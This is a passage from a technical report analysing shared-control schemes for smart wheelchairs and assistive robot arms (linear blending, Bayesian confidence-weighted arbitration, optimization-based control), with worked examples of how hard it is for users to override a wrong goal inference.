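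A weight can also fall when the user resists. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) let people correct a robot arm while it learned a task. Its α drops when the two commands point in different directions, when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, and when the person pushes hard. In the running example, even a light push to the right would bring the target weight almost to zero. The actual weight moves halfway to its target at each time step, so it would fall from 1 to 0.25 in two steps. A push of 0.5 would then be enough to reach the desk.

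This removes the saturation problem but would work badly for some wheelchair users. With the published settings, a full push takes away nearly all the assistance, even if the user is pushing in the direction the software is already steering. Someone whose sip-and-puff switch sends every command at full strength would get almost no help. A strong spasm would override the software as easily as a strong correction.

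### Weighting each command by its quality

Urdiales, Peula and colleagues (2011), in *A new multi-criteria optimization strategy for shared control in wheelchair assisted navigation*, take a different approach and give more weight to whichever command would drive the chair better at that moment:

executed command = (1 − k) × η(autonomy) × autonomy command + k × η(user) × user command

Here k is the user's basic share, normally 0.5, or 0.75 for someone in good physical and cognitive condition. The efficiency η runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of three scores, computed separately for each command:

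- **Smoothness** is exp(−C × the angle between the command and the chair's current heading), so a sharp turn scores low.
- **Directness** is exp(−C × the angle between the command and the planner's next goal).
- **Safety** rises as the command points further away from obstacles.

A correction scores low on the first two because it turns the chair away from its present heading and away from the planner's goal, which the user is trying to change. Suppose the planner has wrongly chosen a doorway 30 degrees to the left of the chair's heading, and the user wants to reach a desk 30 degrees to the right. With C set to 1 per radian and a safety score of 0.9 for both commands, a skilled correction aimed straight at the desk has an efficiency of 0.61, compared with 0.83 for the mistaken command towards the doorway. A clumsy correction that overshoots to 60 degrees has an efficiency of 0.49.

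With those efficiencies fixed, the break-even deflection at k = 0.5 is 1.33 for the skilled correction and 1.68 for the clumsy one, so both fail. At k = 0.75, it drops to 0.66 and 0.83, and both are possible. The constants are invented, but the direction of the effect follows from the formulas. Clumsy users have to push harder than skilled ones, and when the goal is wrong, even a perfect correction scores worse than the error.

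The result is better when the planner has no goal. Directness then depends on the chair's recent heading, averaged over a period that shortens when the user turns consistently. A steady turn can keep a high score, while swaying from side to side lowers it. This partly separates a correction from a tremor, which a fixed α cannot do. But because the score uses the chair's heading, the correction has to turn the chair before it can get more weight.

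Urdiales and colleagues tested the scheme with 30 hospital in-patients in Rome, and all of them drove through a doorway about 90 cm wide. But two in-patients with severe physical disabilities and good cognitive scores had disagreement values of 49 and 55, about twice the group average of 25. They seemed to notice that the chair was correcting them and fought it, although they needed the help.

Urdiales, Peula and colleagues likewise report in *An Adaptive Scheme for Wheelchair Navigation Collaborative Control* that capable users "tend to fight the chair". This is probably not independent evidence, since both papers describe tests at the same hospital in July 2007 and give the same average disability scores. But a later trial of the same chair with 18 adults, summarised in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*, supports the finding.

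One remedy was to use a deliberately mediocre planner. Urdiales and colleagues explain that a very efficient planner would receive most of the weight and make the wheelchair behave like an autonomous robot. Under this scheme, better navigation software therefore makes the chair harder to correct.

Fdez-Carmona and colleagues later changed the user's basic share instead. They criticised efficiency weights for changing abruptly. Their method compared each driver's efficiency with that of typical users in similar situations, using data from more than 80 volunteers, and gave a larger share to drivers who did better. Nine in-patients drove the same route with a fixed share of 0.5 and with the adjusted share. One of them, who had been fighting the assistance, took 190 seconds with the fixed share and 45 with the adjusted one. The software's average contribution to his commands fell from 74% to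 50%. If we read those percentages as α, the break-even deflection in the running example falls from 2.2, which is impossible, to about 0.9, which is possible but hard.

All nine drivers finished faster with the adjusted share. Practice may explain part of the gain if they drove with the fixed share first. One in-patient in the 2011 study halved his time on a similar route just by repeating it.

Jiang and colleagues compared efficiency-weighted blending with their own system and found blending significantly less responsive to the user. They warn that the weights may severely reduce the user's influence in cluttered places. In their system, the joystick moves a goal about 2 m from the chair, and the planner controls the motors. The goal keeps swinging to the right for as long as the user pushes right, so a gentle push held for longer can have the same effect as a hard one. This is an advantage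 over any weighted average of commands for someone who can deflect the stick only to 0.6.

### When two safe commands make an unsafe one

Averaging can also produce a movement that neither the user nor the software commanded. Suppose a pillar stands directly ahead. The user steers right to pass it (+0.5), and the software steers left (-0.5). Both routes are safe, but at α = 0.5 the executed command is 0 and the chair drives into the pillar.

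Trautman uses a similar example to argue that no choice of weights solves the problem. Roughly equal weights are unsafe, a large weight for the software overrides a good choice by the user, and a large weight for the user means the software isn't helping. He argues that the problem arises because the software picks a single best route before the average takes account of the user's command. His alternative keeps several routes open until then. The paper is purely theoretical, but the example can be checked by arithmetic.

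The running example has the same problem, because there is a wall between the doorway and the desk. If the doorway needs a turn command of -0.2 or less, any executed command between -0.2 and +0.2 takes the chair towards the wall. Without assistance, joystick positions from -0.2 to +0.2 produce these commands. At α = 0.5, positions from +0.1 to +0.9 do, which is most of the stick's travel to the right. A weak correction can therefore be more dangerous than no correction, which would have taken the chair through the wrong doorway but not into the wall.

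The usual answer to this objection is to add a safety layer after the blend, which checks each command before the motors execute it. The wheelchair of Urdiales and colleagues had one, and it prevented collisions even when people drove without blending. But a safety layer doesn't decide whether to go left or right, so the chair may stop in front of the pillar with the user still steering right and the software still steering left. Loke and colleagues cite earlier work in which blending schemes deadlocked or behaved unpredictably when the user's intention was ambiguous.

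Another option is to lower α wherever the route divides. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, trained a robot arm's software to follow the user when the possible routes pointed in clearly different directions, and to take more control when they pointed the same way. They tested it only with simulated users. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.2 on the approach to the fork would cut the break-even deflection from 0.9 to 0.38, which both drivers can reach. The user would get less help with tremor for those few seconds, but choosing the direction matters more at a fork than driving smoothly.

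## Confidence-weighted arbitration: how long the wrong belief lasts

With confidence-weighted arbitration, α falls automatically at an ambiguous fork. But when the evidence has clearly favoured the wrong goal, α is too high for even a hard push to overcome. The user has to keep pushing until the software changes its estimate.

### How the weight follows the belief

Many shared-control systems maintain a belief, which is a probability for each of the user's possible goals, and choose actions that advance the most likely one, according to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*. The software updates the belief with each joystick sample by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each goal's probability by the likelihood that a user with that goal would have given this input, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

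The likelihoods come from a model of the user. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the common Boltzmann model for a robot arm. In this model, an input's likelihood rises exponentially with how much it shortens the distance to the goal, minus a penalty for effort. A constant sets how closely people are assumed to follow the best path. Raising it gives each input more weight, so the belief changes faster, whether towards the right goal or the wrong one.

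The simplest rule sets α equal to the belief in the most likely goal. Liu and colleagues instead keep the user's share at a baseline until that belief passes 0.6. Above 0.6, the robot's share grows as the belief rises and as the goal gets closer. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from a user study in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and the particular user.

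### Override time from Bayes' rule

With two candidate goals, Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in log-odds. Let b be the belief in the doorway, which is the wrong goal. The log-odds are L = ln(b / (1 − b)), and each joystick sample adds one term:

new L = old L + ln(likelihood of the input if the goal is the doorway / likelihood if it is the desk)

Suppose each sample of a push to the right is 1.22 times as likely if the user wants the desk. Each sample then lowers L by ln(1.22), or about 0.2 nats (the unit of evidence for natural logarithms). At 10 samples a second, L falls by about 2 nats every second.

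The push succeeds when α has dropped far enough. At full deflection the limit is 0.533, as for linear blending, and the log-odds of 0.533 are 0.13. If α equals b, then:

override time = (starting L − 0.13) / (0.2 nats × 10 samples per second)

| Belief in the doorway when the push starts | Log-odds | Override time at full deflection | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.7 s | 0.35 m |
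| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.5 s | 0.75 m |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.3 s | 1.15 m |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.4 s | 1.70 m |

The times are rounded up to the next sample. Beliefs of 0.95 and 0.999 would both usually count as near certainty, but the override takes more than twice as long at 0.999. When the chair starts with that belief, it covers 1.7 m of its 2 m before it yields, and the remaining 0.3 m is about what it needs to brake gently. If the user also takes 0.6 seconds to react, the chair is already at the fork when it yields.

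Starting from 0.5, the belief reaches 0.999 after only 3.5 seconds of steady steering towards the doorway at the same 0.2 nats per sample. After 10 seconds of such steering, a correction would take another 10 seconds, because the software needs about as long to abandon a belief as it needed to form it. A long, uneventful approach therefore makes the eventual correction slower.

The chair also gives the user little sign that the push is working. When the belief starts at 0.999, two seconds of full deflection change the executed command only from -0.50 to -0.42. The command reaches +0.21 at 3.4 seconds. One sample later the desk becomes the likeliest goal, the autonomy command switches from -0.5 to +0.5, and the executed command jumps to +0.74. After two seconds, a user could conclude that the chair was ignoring the joystick and let go. Showing the belief as it falls might persuade the user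 to keep pushing. Showing only the inferred goal would not help much, because it stays the same until the last moment. Limiting how fast the executed command can change would soften the jump.

A different mapping from belief to α can shorten the wait. Suppose a chair used the threshold that Liu and colleagues use close to the goal, with α rising from 0 at a belief of 0.6 to 1 at a belief of 1. Full deflection would then succeed once the belief fell to 0.81. The override time would drop from 1.5 to 0.8 seconds for a starting belief of 0.95, and from 3.4 to 2.8 seconds for 0.999. Capping α removes the wait for anyone who can push past the resulting break-even deflection.

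### How much evidence a push provides

The 0.2 nats figure is an assumption, and the true value depends on where the goals are. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the effort penalty is the same for both goals and cancels out. If the goals are about equally far away, the evidence in a push is then proportional to how much more progress it makes towards one goal than the other. Goals in similar directions are therefore hard to tell apart.

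Suppose that 0.2 nats is right when the doorway and the desk lie 30 degrees to either side of the chair's heading. If they lay only 10 degrees to either side, the same push would provide about 0.07 nats. Correcting a belief of 0.95 would then take 4.1 seconds instead of 1.5, and the chair would reach the fork slightly before the correction was complete. The angle between the goals widens as the chair approaches them, so a push provides stronger evidence, but the chair has less room left to act on it.

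The model also determines how long a user with a weak push waits. A deflection of 0.6 moves the chair less far sideways than full deflection, so a model based on progress counts it as only 60% as much evidence. From a belief of 0.95, this user would wait 2.5 seconds. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* uses a model in which the likelihood depends only on the angle between the user's input and the motion that would serve each goal. If a push of 0.6 provides the full 0.2 nats, the wait is 1.5 seconds, the same as for full deflection. Once the desk is the most likely goal, the autonomy command also turns right, so this user does not need to overpower the software.

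This is an advantage over linear blending for people with limited strength, but a slight tremor near the centre of the stick can count as much as a deliberate push. The same robot arm system averages the user's input over one second before using it, which reduces the effect of tremor but delays corrections. If the user has been steering left and then pushes equally hard to the right, the average does not favour the right until half a second later.

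How the software interprets a lack of input also matters. In Liu and colleagues' arm system, the robot takes full control when the user releases the joystick, so that people can let it finish the task. If a wheelchair did the same after guessing the wrong goal, it would keep driving there when a tired user let go. Ordinary powered chairs stop when the driver releases the stick, and drivers probably expect the same from a smart one.

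Treating an uncorrected approach as agreement makes late corrections even worse. At 0.2 nats per sample, each extra second before the user notices adds a second of travel and another second of pushing. To help users notice sooner, Liu and colleagues had the robot arm exaggerate its motion towards the inferred goal to show which object it was heading for. This improved users' understanding of the robot's guess and reduced their control effort, both in a simulation with 20 people and in tests of a real arm with 15. On a wheelchair, an early swing to the left could reveal the wrong guess sooner, but would also use up some of the space needed to correct it.

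### Allowing for a change of goal

The calculation so far treats the user's goal as fixed, so old evidence never expires. Ghose and colleagues note that most research on inferring human goals makes this assumption. A simple remedy is to assume a small probability p that the user switches goals at each step. Before each update, the software adjusts the belief:

adjusted b = (1 − p) × b + p × (1 − b)

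It then applies Bayes' rule to the adjusted value. With p at 1%, the belief now levels off at 0.956 under steady steering towards the doorway instead of approaching 1, because the evidence from each sample balances the doubt added by the possibility of a switch. Full deflection to the right then succeeds after 1.2 seconds, however long the chair has been heading for the doorway. This is shorter than the 1.5 seconds the table gives from a belief of 0.95 because the adjustment continues to lower the belief while the user pushes.

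The same change makes the assistance less steady when the guess is right. The last column of the next table shows this effect for a hypothetical user who wants the doorway but has a spasm that holds the stick fully to the right for half a second.

| Chance of a switch per step | Average time between switches | Highest belief | Longest override time | Executed command after a half-second spasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
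| 0 | Never | No limit; 0.999 assumed | 3.4 s | -0.50 |
| 0.17% | 1 minute | 0.993 | 2.0 s | -0.45 |
| 1% | 10 seconds | 0.956 | 1.2 s | -0.23 |
| 5% | 2 seconds | 0.82 | 0.5 s | +0.25 |

At 5%, the spasm takes the chair to the desk. At 1%, the chair still turns left, but less than half as sharply as before. A spasm of 1.2 seconds would turn it towards the desk. The assistance also fades when the user rests. If neutral samples provide no evidence, the belief falls from 0.956 to 0.80 after two seconds without input.

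The 1% is better understood as a tuning value that limits how long a wrong belief can last. It is too high as an estimate of users' behaviour, because they probably do not change their minds every 10 seconds. A designer can calculate p from the longest acceptable override time, but has to recalculate it if the software's update rate changes. At 40 steps a second, 1% per step would mean a switch every 2.5 seconds.

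*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* uses a simpler limit, capping the belief in any goal at 0.95. In the running example, that cap alone would keep the override time to 1.5 seconds. The arm system also provides no assistance until the belief exceeds 0.8, and then sets α to 0.1, so a user could correct it at once with a deflection of 0.28. Its 12 participants took about as long and succeeded about as often as with direct control, but spent less time operating the joystick. Such weak assistance may suit an arm whose user can direct it accurately, but it would remove only a tenth of a wheelchair driver's tremor.

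Another approach is to detect the switch and discard the old evidence. Ghose and colleagues' kitchen robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions and infers a change of recipe when none of them fits any known plan. It then keeps only the actions that could belong to the new recipe. If a wheelchair could detect a switch in half a second and reset its belief to 0.5, full deflection would succeed immediately after the reset. But kitchen actions are distinct steps, such as picking up chocolate while making a salad, whereas half a second of rightward joystick movement could be either a switch or a spasm.

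### A wheelchair that judges by its own position

Carlson and Demiris built the classic wheelchair version of confidence-weighted arbitration. Their software has a list of targets, such as doorways, and calculates a separate confidence score for each:

C = exp(−distance to the target) × exp(−(2/π) × angle between the chair's heading and the target)

Distance is in metres and the angle in radians. The scores need not sum to 1, so they are confidences rather than beliefs, and all of them can be low at once. If the highest score is 0.2 or less, the user has full control. Above 0.2, the software plans a path to the highest-scoring target and uses that score as α.

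Carlson and Demiris chose the threshold of 0.2 by experiment, as the best compromise between missing real targets and detecting false ones. Even a chair facing a doorway directly scores above 0.2 only within 1.61 m of it. If the doorway is 2 m away, as in the running example, the user drives the first 0.4 m without assistance. The confidence rises to 0.37 at 1 m from the doorway and 0.61 at 0.5 m.

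The confidence formula does not include the joystick input, so pushing the joystick away from the wrong doorway lowers the confidence only if the chair turns or moves away. A tremor that does not turn the chair therefore cannot switch the assistance off. But the chair's movement towards the wrong doorway raises the confidence even while the user is pushing the other way.

How far the chair has to turn before the user regains control follows from setting C to 0.2:

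angle = (π/2) × (1.61 − distance)

The chair has to face about 55 degrees away from the target at 1 m, and about 100 degrees away at 0.5 m. The user's task is therefore hardest close to the doorway, where there is least room to turn.

A speed gain makes the disagreement less dangerous. The software multiplies the whole executed command by the following factor, and by zero if the result is negative:

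gain = joystick deflection × cos(angle between the user's direction and the planned direction)

If the two directions differ by 60 degrees, full deflection gives only half speed. At 90 degrees or more, the chair stops. The gain reduces the forward speed and the turn by the same factor, so it slows the chair without changing the shape of its path. The user gets more time to correct a wrong guess before the chair reaches the wrong place.

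The gain can also prevent the turn that would lower the confidence. Suppose the planned direction is 45 degrees to the left on the joystick. If the user pushes 30 degrees to the right, the chair keeps at most about a quarter of its speed. If the user pushes 45 degrees to the right, the directions are 90 degrees apart and the chair stands still. A user who tries to turn right on the spot also gets no movement.

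Carlson and Demiris let the user escape a wrong guess by reversing along the planned path at any time. Normal control returns once the confidence drops to the threshold. This must be a separate rule, since the gain formula alone would stop a reversing chair. At 0.5 m/s, a chair still facing the doorway has to reverse 0.61 m from 1 m away, which takes 1.2 seconds, or 1.11 m from 0.5 m away, which takes 2.2 seconds. The user also needs to know that they can reverse when steering doesn't work.

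The chair performed well when its guesses were right. Carlson and Demiris had 21 able-bodied people drive around an office through three doorways, the narrowest with 10 cm of clearance in total, while responding to a distracting task on a screen. Without assistance, 76% of them had at least one collision. With it, there was only one collision in all the trials, after a castor bearing broke. Assistance increased the average lap time from 32.6 to 36.3 seconds but made joystick movements smoother, with 23% less jerk. Average reaction time in the distracting task fell from 706 to 521 milliseconds at the doorways, which suggests that driving took less attention.

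Some of the safety benefit probably came from a separate obstacle-avoidance layer, which also ran in the assisted trials. More importantly for corrections, the software's only targets were the three doorways on the route, and nobody had to aim for anything else, so the study did not test wrong predictions. Carlson and Demiris noted that a driver who deviates from the expected path may need help or may have changed plans, but their results do not show how well the chair handles the difference.

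A woman who used a manual wheelchair at home and a powered one for longer trips also tried the system. She had two minor crashes without assistance, and the controller prevented similar ones when it was on. She was able to get a drink from a water cooler even though it was not one of the three targets. She said the controller sometimes "overcompensated" when it predicted a collision.

### When the target changes on the way

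Song and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what a change of goal does to this kind of assistance. Their system, Robot Trajectron V2, predicts several possible routes from the recent motion and the surroundings, then combines each prediction with the user's command. For a single command along one of these routes, the autonomy weight works out as:

α = variance of the user's noise / (variance of the user's noise + variance of the prediction)

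If the user's noise and the prediction both have a standard deviation of 0.2, α is 0.5. If the prediction's standard deviation falls to 0.1, α rises to 0.8, which is too high for a full push to overcome in the running example. α also rises with the user's noise, so people with a strong tremor get the most help but have the most difficulty correcting the system, unless the correction makes it choose a different route.

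In the target-switch experiment, one monkey steered a virtual robot through a neural implant, and the target moved when the robot was about halfway there. Over 1,786 trials, the monkey reached the new target within 10 seconds in 67.4% of trials with assistance and 79.7% without it. The assistance system generally adapted if the monkey changed course promptly, but when the monkey turned late, the system often already had high confidence in the old target and overrode the monkey's commands.

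The same assistance helped considerably when the target stayed in place. With a fixed obstacle in the way, two monkeys succeeded in 71.5% of trials with assistance and 42.0% without it. When the obstacle appeared during the movement, one monkey succeeded in 79.4% of trials with assistance and 57.1% without it. Testing only with fixed targets would have made the system look clearly better than direct control.

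Like other goal-switch tests, this one leaves out the time it takes to notice a wrong guess. One animal with an implant is also a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect in people using joysticks. But the failures had the same cause as in the log-odds calculation. The later the correction came, the higher the system's confidence in the old target was, and the less time remained to change its prediction.

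A separate study with 26 people using a keyboard shows that wrong guesses can persist even when the user does not change target. Each person completed 20 trials with direct control, 20 with Robot Trajectron V2 and 20 with an older method that pulled the robot towards likely goals and pushed it away from obstacles.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
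| Older method | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Robot Trajectron V2 | 97.3% | 0% | 2.7% |

Robot Trajectron V2 eliminated collisions, and 19 participants liked it best. But in about 14 of 520 trials, participants gave 100 inputs without reaching the goal, which is the worst possible result for override time. In some of these trials, the system kept them from choosing another way around an obstacle. In others, it assigned too much confidence to a different target and trapped the robot near it. Song and colleagues left these trials out of the average completion times.

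They attribute the failures to the training data, which came from a route planner, not from the participants. The system sometimes resisted movements that a person might make but the planner would not. Training it on each user's own driving might help, but someone with poor motor control would first have to complete many drives successfully.

When the robot had to pass one possible goal to reach another, the older method sometimes wrongly identified the nearer one as the target and kept the robot from leaving, so the robot oscillated. Wheelchair users often pass one doorway to reach the next, and a chair that raises α near every possible goal could pull them towards each doorway they pass.

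### Timid and aggressive assistance

Researchers knew early on that wrong guesses do more harm when assistance is strong. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students move their own arms to make a robot grasp the farther of two objects. In half of the tasks, the robot aimed for the correct object from the start. In the other half, it aimed for whichever object was closer, which at first was the wrong one.

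The robot's confidence increased as it approached its chosen object. In the timid mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but stopped at a maximum, so the user always kept some influence. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold.

Timid assistance was faster whenever the robot was wrong, on both easy and hard tasks. Aggressive assistance was faster for every participant on hard tasks when the robot was right. On easy tasks when the robot was right, the two modes took about the same time and participants disagreed about which was better. Some preferred the timid mode because they felt more in control. Overall, tasks took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot was wrong and 19.4 seconds longer with aggressive assistance, compared with an average of about 28 seconds per task.

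The study had only eight students, and its robot guessed wrong in half of the tasks, which makes aggressive assistance look worse than it would with a better predictor. For a wheelchair, the right strength of assistance depends on how often the software guesses wrong, how serious the consequences are, and how much help the driver needs. Dragan and Srinivasa also found that, once participants had seen the robot make a mistake, they did not trust the aggressive mode and could not tell from its motion whether it was right. An occasional error under strong assistance can therefore reduce the benefit of later correct guesses.

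### When the right goal is not on the list

Because the probabilities sum to 1, a goal that fits the evidence badly can still have a high belief if the others fit even worse. No update rate can fix this. Suppose the user's driving has a likelihood of 0.001 if the goal is the doorway and 0.00001 if it is a cupboard. Neither goal explains the driving well, but with equal starting probabilities the belief in the doorway is 0.99.

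Suppose the user wants the desk, but the software's list contains only the doorway and the cupboard, which is further to the left. Pushing right fits the doorway badly but the cupboard worse, so the push raises the software's belief that the user wants the doorway. The longer the user tries to correct the chair, the more strongly it steers towards the doorway. The override time is infinite, and a goal-change probability only limits how high the belief can go.

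Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot arm. They moved the arm along an ideal path to a goal missing from its list of two. The belief in one listed goal quickly rose to 1, so a belief-based rule would have left the user with no control. But the confidence in both listed goals stayed low enough for the user to keep full control.

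Their confidence score, β, measures how well one goal explains the user's driving without comparing it with the others:

β = (number of time steps × number of control dimensions) / (2 × (λ + excess cost))

The excess cost is the cost of the user's path so far, plus the cost of the best way to finish from the current position, minus the cost of the best path to that goal. The constant λ keeps the score finite when the user's path is perfect. Zurek and colleagues use α for the user's share, so the autonomy weight in this report is 1 − 1/β, or zero if β is below 1. In the running example, full deflection to the right would succeed once β fell to 2.14.

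In an online study, 11 people compared this method with a version that increased assistance near the most likely goal. When the intended goal or task was missing from the list, the confidence-based method required significantly less effort and produced smaller errors, and it performed about as well as no assistance. When the goal was on the list, it performed about as well as the other method, so stopping assistance when the robot could not tell what the user wanted had little downside, at least in a simulator.

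The score responds more slowly when the user changes their mind late. It divides the excess cost by the elapsed time, so if the user drives accurately towards the doorway for twice as long, a later detour has to add roughly twice as much excess cost before β falls to the same level. Calculating the score over only the last few seconds would probably make it more responsive, but also more sensitive to tremor.

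*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* includes a more immediate check, which returns full control to the user if their input points more than 90 degrees away from the assistance for every listed goal. This would detect a user pulling backwards from the doorway but not one steering towards a desk 60 degrees to the side, so a wheelchair would need a stricter limit.

Noisy steering can also lower confidence. Zurek and colleagues warn that an extremely noisy operator heading for a known goal may look like someone heading for an unknown one. For a wheelchair user with severe tremor, the chair would then withdraw its help when the user needed it. Before relying on a confidence score, a designer should have the intended user steer to a known goal several times, on good days and bad ones, and check that confidence stays high enough to keep the assistance on.

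## Optimization-based shared control: when the plan changes sides

A chair that uses a confidence score works out how far to trust the software and then mixes the two commands. Optimization-based shared control instead executes the movement with the lowest cost, without a separate mixing step. The cost includes departure from the joystick command and can also include departure from the route to the inferred goal, while safety limits rule out movements that would hit something. A movement can be a single turn command or a short trajectory over the next few seconds. The software repeats the calculation as new measurements arrive, as *A Unified Approach to 3 Basic Challenges in Shared Autonomy* (2015) describes.

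In open space, this can amount to linear blending. But near an obstacle, the user may push harder and harder with almost no result until the chair suddenly takes the other route.

### In open space, the cheapest command is a blend

The simplest cost for a turn command x has two squared terms:

cost = (x − user command)² + λ × (x − autonomy command)²

The constant λ sets how much the goal matters compared with the joystick. At the lowest cost the slope is zero, which gives:

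x = (user command + λ × autonomy command) / (1 + λ)

This is linear blending with α = λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, α is 0.5, so the user in the running example needs a deflection of 0.9 to reach the desk. For any λ, the break-even deflection is 0.2 + 0.7λ. A user capable of full deflection can correct the chair up to λ = 1.14, and one who can only reach 0.6 can correct it up to λ = 0.57. Converting a planner's weights to α this way is a quick check that can be done before anyone uses the chair.

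Trautman derived the same result from probabilities. He gave the planner's route a bell-shaped distribution with variance σ² and assigned lower probability to larger disagreements with the user, with γ setting the tolerance. The most probable command is then a linear blend in which the planner's share is α = γ / (γ + σ²). High confidence in the planned route means a small σ², which gives the planner a large share even if that route doesn't lead where the user wants to go.

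The equivalence ends when a safety limit takes effect. If an obstacle on the right restricts the chair to turns of +0.1 or less, no joystick push can produce a turn of +0.2 at any value of λ. Jiang and colleagues warn that planners that include the joystick input in their cost function may depart significantly from the user's command when avoiding obstacles.

### A wall between the routes creates two valleys

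In the running example, turn commands between -0.2 and +0.2 lead into the wall between the doorway and the desk. If the planner forbids them, the allowed commands form two separate ranges, each with its own minimum cost. The table shows the lowest-cost command for λ = 1.

| User's deflection | Executed command without the wall | Executed command with the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
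| 0.2 | -0.15 | -0.20 |
| 0.4 | -0.05 | -0.20 |
| 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| 1.0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Between deflections of 0.1 and 0.5, pushing harder does not change the plan. At 0.5 the two sides have the same objective value, and just beyond it the plan jumps from -0.20 to +0.20.

The wall therefore makes this correction easier, since a stick deflection of 0.5 is enough, whereas blending needs 0.9. Someone who can deflect the stick only to 0.6 could correct this chair but not the blended one. The planner also never averages two safe commands into an unsafe one.

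The disadvantage is that the user gets no sign of progress. At a deflection of 0.4, the chair turns left exactly as it did at 0.2, so a user could reasonably conclude that pushing is useless. The plan can also change sides with every swing if a user with a tremor of 0.2 holds the stick at about 0.5. A heavy chair would average the alternating commands and roll towards the wall.

Waiting makes the jump harder to trigger. Suppose the chair has drifted so far left that it needs +0.5 to clear the wall on the desk side, while -0.1 still takes it through the doorway. The midpoint of the forbidden range has then moved from 0 to +0.2, and the deflection needed to trigger the jump has risen from 0.5 to 0.9.

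The figures also assume that the software compares both valleys. Many optimization routines make small improvements to the previous plan, so they can stay in the doorway valley even when the desk valley is lower. With a hard limit at the wall, such a routine might never cross, however hard the user pushes. A safer design computes the best plan on each side separately and then compares the two.

### What moves the jump

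#### Planning horizon

The horizon is how far ahead the planner looks. At 0.5 m/s, a horizon of 2 seconds covers 1 m, so a chair that starts 2 m from the fork drives for 2 seconds before the wall affects its plan. Until then, the chair behaves as it would under blending. With λ = 1, a user who pushes to 0.6 gets only +0.05, almost straight ahead. When the wall comes within range, the plan jumps to +0.20, but by then the chair has covered half the distance to the fork. With a horizon of 4 seconds, the same push succeeds at once.

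A longer horizon can also make the chair harder to correct, depending on how the planner adds up the costs. Suppose it counts departure from the joystick once but adds a goal penalty of 0.1 for every future step. If the chair holds one turn command throughout, ten steps give λ = 1 and twenty give λ = 2. Doubling the horizon then raises the break-even deflection from 0.9 to 1.6 in open space, and from 0.5 to 1.0 at the wall. A designer who extends the horizon for safety should therefore recheck the balance between the terms. The planner can avoid the problem by also counting the joystick term at every step.

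#### Smoothness and commitment

Planners often penalise changes from the last command to keep the ride smooth and stop the plan from switching back and forth. This adds a third term, μ × (x − last command)², whose effect depends on whether there is a wall.

In open space, the term only delays the correction. With λ = 1, μ = 8 and 10 updates a second, a full push takes 11 updates, or about a second, to bring the executed command to +0.2. The break-even deflection is still 0.9.

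At the wall, the same term raises the deflection needed for the jump from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.2μ. With μ = 8, the threshold is 2.1, so the chair never changes sides. Each update compares a small saving with the full penalty for crossing, and these savings don't accumulate across updates. A smoothness setting that causes a tolerable delay in an empty room can therefore prevent the user from correcting the chair at a fork.

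A modest penalty is useful. With μ = 1, the plan changes sides when the deflection rises above 0.7 and changes back only when it falls below 0.3. Tremor smaller than 0.2 around the midpoint of 0.5 no longer makes the plan alternate, and the user can reduce the deflection a little after the correction succeeds. But a user whose deflection reaches only 0.6 can't make the plan change sides unless μ is 0.5 or less.

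### Hindsight optimization on a robot arm

The costs so far contain one goal, which may be wrong. Hindsight optimization includes all the candidates. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, introduced it for a robot arm. For each possible action, the software calculates the cost of reaching every goal, multiplies each cost by the belief in that goal, and adds the results:

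expected cost of an action = sum over goals of (belief in the goal × cost of the action if that were the goal)

The name comes from an approximation that calculates each goal's cost as if the robot will know the user's goal from the next step onwards. This makes the calculation fast enough to run 50 times a second, but it also means that the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants.

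Far from the goals, the assistance pulls towards all of them in proportion to their probabilities. Motion that serves several goals continues even when the software cannot tell which one the user wants, while sideways pulls in opposite directions cancel. The software estimates the probabilities only from the user's inputs, not from the robot's own motion. Otherwise, moving towards a wrong goal would raise that goal's estimated probability, as happens with the wheelchair of Carlson and Demiris.

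Optimization-based shared control also differs from blending in how it combines the two commands. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) note that the robot executes the user's action plus the assistance. The software approximates the goal cost by its slope, so the goal exerts a constant pull. A squared goal cost would pull harder the further the command is from the goal's route, which produces an average of the two commands.

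Suppose a wheelchair used this rule, with a pull of -0.5 for the doorway and +0.5 for the desk. If b is the belief in the doorway:

executed command = user command + 0.5 − b

break-even deflection = b − 0.3

Even at a belief of 1 in the wrong goal, a deflection of 0.7 succeeds immediately, whereas under confidence-weighted arbitration a full push took 3.4 seconds to overcome a belief of 0.999. A user who reaches only 0.6 has to wait until the belief falls to 0.9. If the weaker push provides 60% as much evidence as a full one, the wait is 0.7 seconds from a belief of 0.95, but 4 seconds from 0.999, when the chair is already at the fork. The designer also has to limit the pull, since a pull of -1 would again make correction impossible at high beliefs.

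A drawback of adding the commands is that it passes all of a user's tremor to the motors, whereas a blend with α = 0.5 halves it.

#### Faster, with less sense of control

Javdani and colleagues compared this method with confidence-based blending in two studies. In one, 10 people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and used less joystick input (p = 0.021), but felt less in control. One participant wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". On a scale from 1 (preferred blending) to 7 (preferred hindsight optimization), the average rating was 2.9, which was not significantly different from neutral.

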